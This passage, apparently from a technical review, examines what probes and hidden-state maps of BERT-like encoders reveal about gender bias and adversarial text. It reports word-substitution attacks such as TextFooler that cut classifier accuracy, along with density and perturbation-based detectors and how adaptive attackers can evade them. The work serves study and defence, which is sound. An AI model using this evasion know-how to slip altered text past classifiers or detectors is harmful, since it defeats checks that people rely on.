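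DeepView, which maps a classifier's decisions, might be better suited to finding biased treatment, but Roberts and colleagues mention bias only as a reason to inspect encoders and do not test for it.

### What a perfect probe score means

Probes measure more directly whether hidden states contain a group attribute. Schröder and colleagues averaged each text's final hidden states and trained a linear probe to recognise groups. They report PR-AUC, which is based on precision (the share of flagged texts that have the label) and recall (the share of labelled texts that the probe flags). A perfect probe scores 1. Random guessing scores the share of texts that have the label, so if 5% of texts mention a group, guessing scores 0.05. A score of 0.18 may therefore be far better than chance, and it doesn't mean 18% accuracy.

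| Dataset | What the label records | BERT | OpenAI's embedding models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | Binary gender, from the pronouns in a biography | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Groups in statements written to express stereotypes | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Jigsaw | Every mention of a group in a comment | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SBIC | Only groups targeted by hate speech | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The probe's score of 1.00 on BIOS shows only that "he" and "she" can be read from BERT's averaged hidden states. The gender labels come from pronouns that are still in the text, and the average includes the positions of those pronouns. To test whether BERT can infer gender from someone's job or style of writing, researchers would have to remove names and pronouns before running the probe. Pruthi and colleagues' biographies still held clues to gender without the pronouns, but much weaker ones.

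The low score on SBIC has several possible causes. A probe has to recognise both the group and the attack on it, because a harmless sentence about the same group doesn't get the label. Schröder and colleagues also warn that the datasets cover different groups and that annotators may have been inconsistent. On CrowS-Pairs, by contrast, OpenAI's models scored higher than BERT, so the labels allow a score above BERT's 0.49.

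A more complex probe did not solve the problem. On CrowS-Pairs, a probe with one hidden layer scored 0.08 lower than the linear probe for BERT. Control tasks would help separate information in BERT from what either probe learns during training.

### Bias after apparent removal

Subtracting a gender direction from word vectors may not fully remove gender bias. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two methods for removing this bias. Each method reduced bias by its own definition, but the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, and this information could still be recovered.

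The occupation vectors above show how this can happen. Setting the first entry to zero makes "she" and "he" identical, so no occupation is closer to one than to the other. But the second entries are still 4.0 and 3.8 for "nurse" and "hairdresser" and 1.0 and 1.2 for "engineer" and "plumber", so the jobs still form the same two groups. A probe trained on a few of them could assign the rest to the correct group.

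Gonen and Goldberg studied word vectors without context, so their experiments do not establish how well bias removal works in BERT. They do show why a score of zero on an association test is not enough evidence that bias is gone. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied their head scores to BERT models that other researchers had already treated to reduce bias. These models had fewer bias heads, but some remained, and in most of the models some heads that had reduced the SEAT score before treatment increased it afterward.

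### Do internal measures predict outcomes?

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) compared association scores for word vectors with bias in the systems built on them, and found no reliable correlation across tasks and languages. A developer who picks the encoder with the lowest association score may therefore not get the fairest application.

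In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad and colleagues (2022) reduced bias in a model's outcomes during fine-tuning and measured what changed inside it. A probe that measures how easily gender can be extracted tracked the change better than an association test did. This suggests that part of the earlier failure came from the choice of internal measure. The probe still can't replace measuring outcomes, because comparing it with them is how researchers establish that it works.

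Dusi, citing Orgad and colleagues among others, writes that a model can look fair internally and still produce biased results, or contain stereotypical associations that never affect its task. Fine-tuning is one likely reason, because most of the tests above use a pretrained encoder, while the interview decision comes from a fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model's classifier may ignore the gender direction or rely on it heavily.

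### Swapping names and pronouns

A swap test measures dependence directly. Researchers change "she" to "he", replace the name, keep everything else, and run the fine-tuned model on both versions. These invented scores come from a model that invites applicants with a score of at least 0.50:

| Application | Score with "she" | Score with "he" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.70 | +0.08 |
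| 2 | 0.55 | 0.49 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.55 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.66 | −0.05 |

The average change is only +0.01, but the average absolute change is 0.065, and two of the four decisions change. The first average measures whether the model favours one gender overall, and the second measures how much individual scores depend on the swap, so a report should include both.

Some of that dependence may have nothing to do with gender. Changing "Emily" to "Daniel" also changes how common the name is, what age or class it suggests, and perhaps how many pieces the tokenizer cuts it into. Replacing "Emily" with "Sarah" provides a baseline. If swaps within a gender change the score by 0.06 on average, a change of 0.065 between genders is weak evidence of gender bias. The altered text also has to make sense. "Her" becomes "his" or "him" depending on the sentence, and a swap that leaves "he was captain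 of the women's team" may change the score because the text is odd, as deleting words can.

The internal views become more useful once a swap has changed the decision. Restoring the outputs of single heads, as Chen and colleagues did for media bias, would identify the heads that carry the swap's effect to the decision, which SEAT scores for heads cannot do.

A model can pass a pronoun-swap test and still treat women worse than men, because an application may mention a women's college or a career break, and swapping the pronouns leaves those clues in place. To find out whether this happens, a company using the model has to compare outcomes for real applicants. Suppose the model invites 70 of 100 qualified women and 85 of 100 qualified men to interview. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 26, whether or not pronouns affected any of the scores. Someone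 also has to decide who counts as qualified without relying on past hiring decisions that may have been unfair.

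## What can these views reveal about adversarial inputs?

An adversarial input is a text that someone has changed so that a model gets it wrong, although people would still read it the same way. One example is a spam message reworded to get past a filter. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, distinguish changes to characters, words and whole sentences. These are invented examples based on the review "The movie was surprisingly good, I really enjoyed it!":

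| Kind of change | Example | What the encoder receives |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | "movie" becomes "film" | One familiar token in place of another |
| Typing error | "enjoyed" becomes "enjoyde" | Several word pieces in place of one token |
| Added distraction | A web address after the review | All the original tokens plus new ones |

A small typing error can disturb an encoder disproportionately because the tokenizer splits the misspelled word into pieces. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) reports that changing one character disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping a whole word.

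A view of the model's internals could help people pick out altered texts in a collection or predict, before any attack, which texts the model would get wrong after a small change.

### How far accuracy falls

TextFooler, an attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin and colleagues, 2020), replaces words with similar ones until the prediction changes. According to *Breaking BERT* (2025), it cut BERT's accuracy on classification tasks to between a fifth and a seventh of its original level. Wang and Lin ran it on later encoders too, along with TextBugger, an attack that also misspells words. These are their results for SST-2 without any defence:

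| Model | Original texts | After TextFooler | After TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 93.8% | 7.8% | 31.5% |
| DeBERTa-base | 95.2% | 8.6% | 39.7% |

The newer encoders are more accurate on ordinary texts but hardly better at withstanding TextFooler.

These figures depend heavily on how closely an altered text must match the original's meaning. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) also tests a version of TextFooler that accepts only closer substitutes. On SST-2, this version produced about 80 successful alterations from some 1,700 texts. A strict reader might therefore reject many of the changes behind the 6.6%.

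Typing errors that aren't designed to fool the model also lower accuracy. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared BERT with PIXEL, an encoder that reads text as images and so needs no fixed vocabulary, in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*. They fine-tuned both on clean text and then tested them on text with typing errors. PIXEL lost substantially less accuracy than BERT, but it was less accurate on clean text, scoring 85.9% on SST-2 compared with BERT's 92.3%.

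ModernBERT has a similar weakness in a different task, recognising AI-written text. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) included altered texts in the model's training, after which simple character changes had almost no effect on detection. But when the AI-written texts were paraphrased, the model caught only 51% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### One altered review among 5,000

Roberts and colleagues tested whether DeepView, which colours a map by the classifier's predictions, can help an analyst find an altered text. They chose a negative film review from Adversarial GLUE, a published collection of altered texts. The attack had added a randomly generated web address, which does not change the reviewer's opinion. They mapped this review with 5,000 random sentences from SST-2, using the [CLS] vectors of their multi-task encoder.

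Roberts and colleagues noticed two areas with a pale background, where the classifier was uncertain, and zoomed in on the larger one. They started with the leftmost text because the background was palest on the left, and the fifth text they read was the altered review. The same area also contained an original SST-2 sentence with noise resembling typing errors.

Five texts picked at random would include the altered one about once in a thousand attempts, so the map narrowed the search. But this is a single success with one kind of attack, and the analysts knew the altered review was there. They also chose the region and the starting point by eye. If the pale area had held 50 texts, five picked from it at random would have included the altered one 10% of the time.

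The most important missing comparison is with a list of the texts sorted by the classifier's confidence. The pale background that guided the analysts shows the classifier's confidence for reconstructed vectors. A sorted list would use its confidence for the actual texts and would not require comparing every pair of texts. If the altered review was among the five texts the classifier was least certain about, the analysts could have found it just as quickly with the list. For this attack, searching the texts for "http" might have been even faster.

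The choice of ordinary texts probably made the task easier too. SST-2's validation set has 872 sentences, so at least 4,128 of the 5,000 came from the training set. Models are usually more confident about texts they were trained on, which would leave fewer ordinary texts in the pale areas. New reviews would be a more realistic test.

If an alteration makes the classifier confidently wrong, the altered text lies in a strongly coloured region among texts that really have the predicted label. Neither the pale areas nor a list sorted by confidence would lead an analyst to it, and even a better test could not remove this limitation.

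### Measuring how unusual a text is

An altered text may also be unusual in ways that a flat map hides. t-SNE and UMAP tend to conceal outliers, and a single inserted point can break up the clusters on a t-SNE map. Yoo and colleagues therefore look for unusual texts without drawing a map:

1. They run the training texts through the fine-tuned model and save the 768 numbers that the classifier would use for each text.
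2. Kernel PCA, a version of PCA that can follow curved patterns, reduces these to 100 numbers.
3. For each class, they calculate the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. They use only a compact subset of the texts, so that outliers have less influence.
4. They flag a new text if its density is low.

The density of a text with vector z is proportional to

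exp(−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated entries, with an average of (4, 0) and variances of 1 and 0.25. A review at (5, 0) scores exp(−½ × 1/1) = 0.61, while one at (4, 1) scores exp(−½ × 1/0.25) = 0.14. Both are at a distance of 1 from the average, but the second scores lower because it differs in the entry that normally varies less.

Yoo and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary texts. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of altered texts the detector caught across the attacks they tried.

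| Dataset | Median length in words | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 161 | 87.8–98.8% | 95.2–98.9% |
| AG News | 44 | 88.7–98.2% | 84.5–94.4% |
| SST-2 | 16 | 48.0–66.1% | 52.0–74.1% |

Detection is worse on SST-2, possibly because the texts are short. For one attack on SST-2, a simpler detector that looks for rare words caught 79.9% of the altered texts, compared with 54.3% for the density method on BERT. Inspecting hidden states is therefore not always better than inspecting the words.

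A false-alarm rate of 10% is high when altered texts are rare. Suppose a website receives 10,000 short reviews, of which 100 are altered. At the 66.1% detection rate, the detector would catch 66 of them but also flag 990 ordinary reviews, so only about one flag in 16 would be correct. The detector would raise about 500 false alarms in a collection like that of Roberts and colleagues, which has one altered text among 5,000.

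Density helps because most attacks stop as soon as the label changes. The altered text is then likely to lie just across the boundary, where ordinary texts are scarce. An attacker who knows this can keep changing the text until it looks more typical of the wrong class. When Yoo and colleagues simulated such an attacker on IMDB, the detector's AUROC for TextFooler attacks on BERT fell from 97.7% to 94.7%. An attacker with full access to the model could evade the detector, but the resulting texts had more grammatical errors and drifted further from the original meaning. *Adaptive Attack Detection in Text Classification* (2023) cites a 2017 warning that density estimates miss altered inputs close to the wrong class.

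Later detectors use explanations as evidence. The one in *Alert-ME* (2023) had a false-alarm rate of 0.6% to 5% and missed 3.6% to 13.6% of altered texts. These rates look much better than Yoo and colleagues' results for SST-2, but the two studies used different tests. Detection was weaker for BAE, an attack that uses BERT itself to suggest new words.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) ranks the words of a text by importance, masks up to 20 of them one at a time, and measures how far the average of the final hidden states moves. A small recurrent network then uses these distances and the importance scores to classify the text as altered or not. Averaged over 18 combinations of dataset, attack and model, the accuracy was 88.5% when gradients ranked the words. With attention rollout it was 79.1%, barely better than the 77.5% with randomly chosen words. Half of the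 texts in these tests were altered, and the results don't include a separate false-alarm rate.

Tuck and Verma attribute their results to the instability of the altered words. On average, masking a word moved the hidden states about twice as far in altered texts as in ordinary ones (0.028 against 0.014). But the ratio was nearly the same for randomly chosen words (0.026 against 0.013), which suggests the whole text is less stable, not just the words the attacker changed.

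One possible reason is that the altered texts are close to the decision boundary, as many ordinary but ambiguous texts are. Neither Yoo and colleagues nor Tuck and Verma include the classifier's own confidence score in their main comparisons, so it's unclear how much these detectors add beyond that score.

Detectors trained on altered texts can also fail on new kinds of attack. When Tuck and Verma trained a detector on misspellings and tested it on word substitutions that fit the context, its F1 score fell from 0.943 to 0.649. If half of the test texts were altered, a detector that flagged everything would score higher, at 0.667.

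### Following a change through the layers

VisBERT, which maps a question and its passage layer by layer, lets users edit the passage. Van Aken and colleagues suggest adding distracting facts to see whether the tokens still go through the same phases. They give no worked example, but they report that clusters are less distinct when the model is less confident. If that holds generally, indistinct clusters might be an early sign that a distracting fact could make the model answer a question wrongly.

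In *What does BERT learn from Arabic machine reading comprehension datasets?*, Albilali, Al-Twairesh and Hosny (2021) ran an experiment of this kind with AraBERT, a BERT-base model for Arabic. They added a scrambled, unreadable sentence to each passage and left the correct answer in place. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference for each choice of words in the added sentence.

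| Test set | Original | Question and a random sentence | Answer and a random sentence | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 68.9 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 44.1 |
| XQuAD | 25.9 | 13.9 | 23.0 | 18.7 |
| MLQA | 23.7 | 12.7 | 20.0 | 19.5 |
| WikiReading | 63.0 | 53.1 | 58.4 | – |

When combined with a random sentence, words from the question did more harm than words from the answer in all four test sets, though the difference was small on TyDi QA. This supports Albilali and colleagues' conclusion that AraBERT relies partly on matching keywords.

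Albilali and colleagues mapped a model's hidden states for a question about when the footballer Kevin De Bruyne joined Manchester City. The model correctly answered 2015, but answered 2012 after they added a scrambled sentence. On the PCA map of layer 7, the question's tokens overlapped with those of the added sentence and lay far from the sentence that contained the answer. The researchers conclude that such maps can reveal errors in earlier layers.

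The map of the original passage weakens that conclusion, because the question's tokens were already far from the supporting sentence and the model still answered correctly. The overlap is also weak evidence of an error, because the added sentence repeats words from the question and would probably lie close to it even if the model answered correctly. The model still answered nearly half of the altered TyDi QA questions correctly, so a better test would check whether the overlap is absent in those cases.

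The map of layer 11 is more suggestive. Before the change, 2015 was close to the other years in the passage, including 2012, whereas the answer to another question was well separated from the points around it. This might have indicated in advance that 2012 was a strong competing answer. The classifier's scores for the possible answers would also show a close competing answer, without losing information by reducing the vectors to two dimensions.

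Conti and colleagues studied much smaller changes in a BERT fine-tuned on IMDB reviews. They replaced one token at a time with the vocabulary entry whose initial vector was most similar. For each of 500 reviews, they selected the five replacements that changed the initial vectors least. These mostly affected punctuation marks and numbers. They measured the distance between the original and altered hidden states in each layer. The average distance grew with each layer except the last, and the distances varied more between reviews in the deeper layers.

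The growth in distance shows that even a change of punctuation can spread through the network, but its size is hard to judge without knowing the lengths of the hidden-state vectors. If the distance doubles while the vectors also double in length, the distance relative to their length stays the same.

In a separate test, replacing a rare word moved its vector further than replacing a common word did. This distance was measured before the first attention step, so it mainly reflects how far a word's vector is from its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. It doesn't show that a classifier is more vulnerable to changes in rare words.

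Conti and colleagues did not test whether the predictions changed, and the distance a vector moves is not enough to tell. Suppose the boundary between positive and negative reviews is flat, and a review's [CLS] vector lies 0.3 units away from it. Moving the vector 6 units parallel to the boundary would leave the label unchanged, but moving it 0.5 units straight towards the boundary would reverse the label. To find a classifier's weak points, researchers have to measure movement towards the boundary or run the classifier on the altered text.

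### What an attack search adds

A map of existing reviews shows how the model handles those reviews, but an attacker can choose any text that people would read the same way. If each of the nine words in the film review had ten acceptable substitutes, there would be 90 versions with one word changed, 3,600 with two changed, and more than 2 billion altogether. Most of these versions are not in any dataset, so they don't appear on the map.

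A review's distance from the boundary does not show how easily an attack can change its classification. An attacker has to keep the change in wording small, but a small change can move the [CLS] vector a long way. Suppose one review lies 5 units from the boundary and another lies 1 unit from it. If the best single substitution moves the first review 6 units towards the boundary and the second only 0.5, the attack succeeds only on the first, even though it started farther away. The map shows only the final layer's output for the original wording, but how far a substitution moves the vector depends on all 12 layers.

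An internal measure might still indicate how vulnerable a model is overall. Chauhan and Kaul proposed their score for the shape of [CLS] clouds partly for this purpose, because some attacks took nearly 15 hours to process 1,000 sentences. Across ten datasets, the score's rank correlation with an attack's success rate was significant at the 5% level for only one of the six attacks. With so few datasets, the correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant. A simpler score based on density did better for two of the attacks. Neither score identifies which texts an attacker could alter successfully.

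An attack search finds such texts by running the model on many altered versions. It keeps changes that lower the probability of the correct label and stops when the predicted label changes or no permitted changes remain. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler needed an average of 625 runs of RoBERTa per text. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), most successful alterations changed only one word. One successful alteration proves a weakness if people agree that the meaning is the same.

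A failed search for adversarial inputs is weak evidence that the model is safe, because a different search might succeed. Wang and Lin describe work on models so confident that their probabilities hardly change when the text does. If the probability stays at 0.9999 after every substitution, the search cannot use it to identify which substitutions bring the model closer to a mistake. The model then appears robust even though a successful alteration may exist.

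Researchers can also use the results of a search to test whether a map helps predict which texts are vulnerable to attack. They could attack a few hundred reviews and compare the success rate near the boundary with the rate far from it. If attacks succeeded much more often near the boundary, and the same pattern held on new reviews and with another attack, distance from the boundary would be a quick way to decide which texts to test first.
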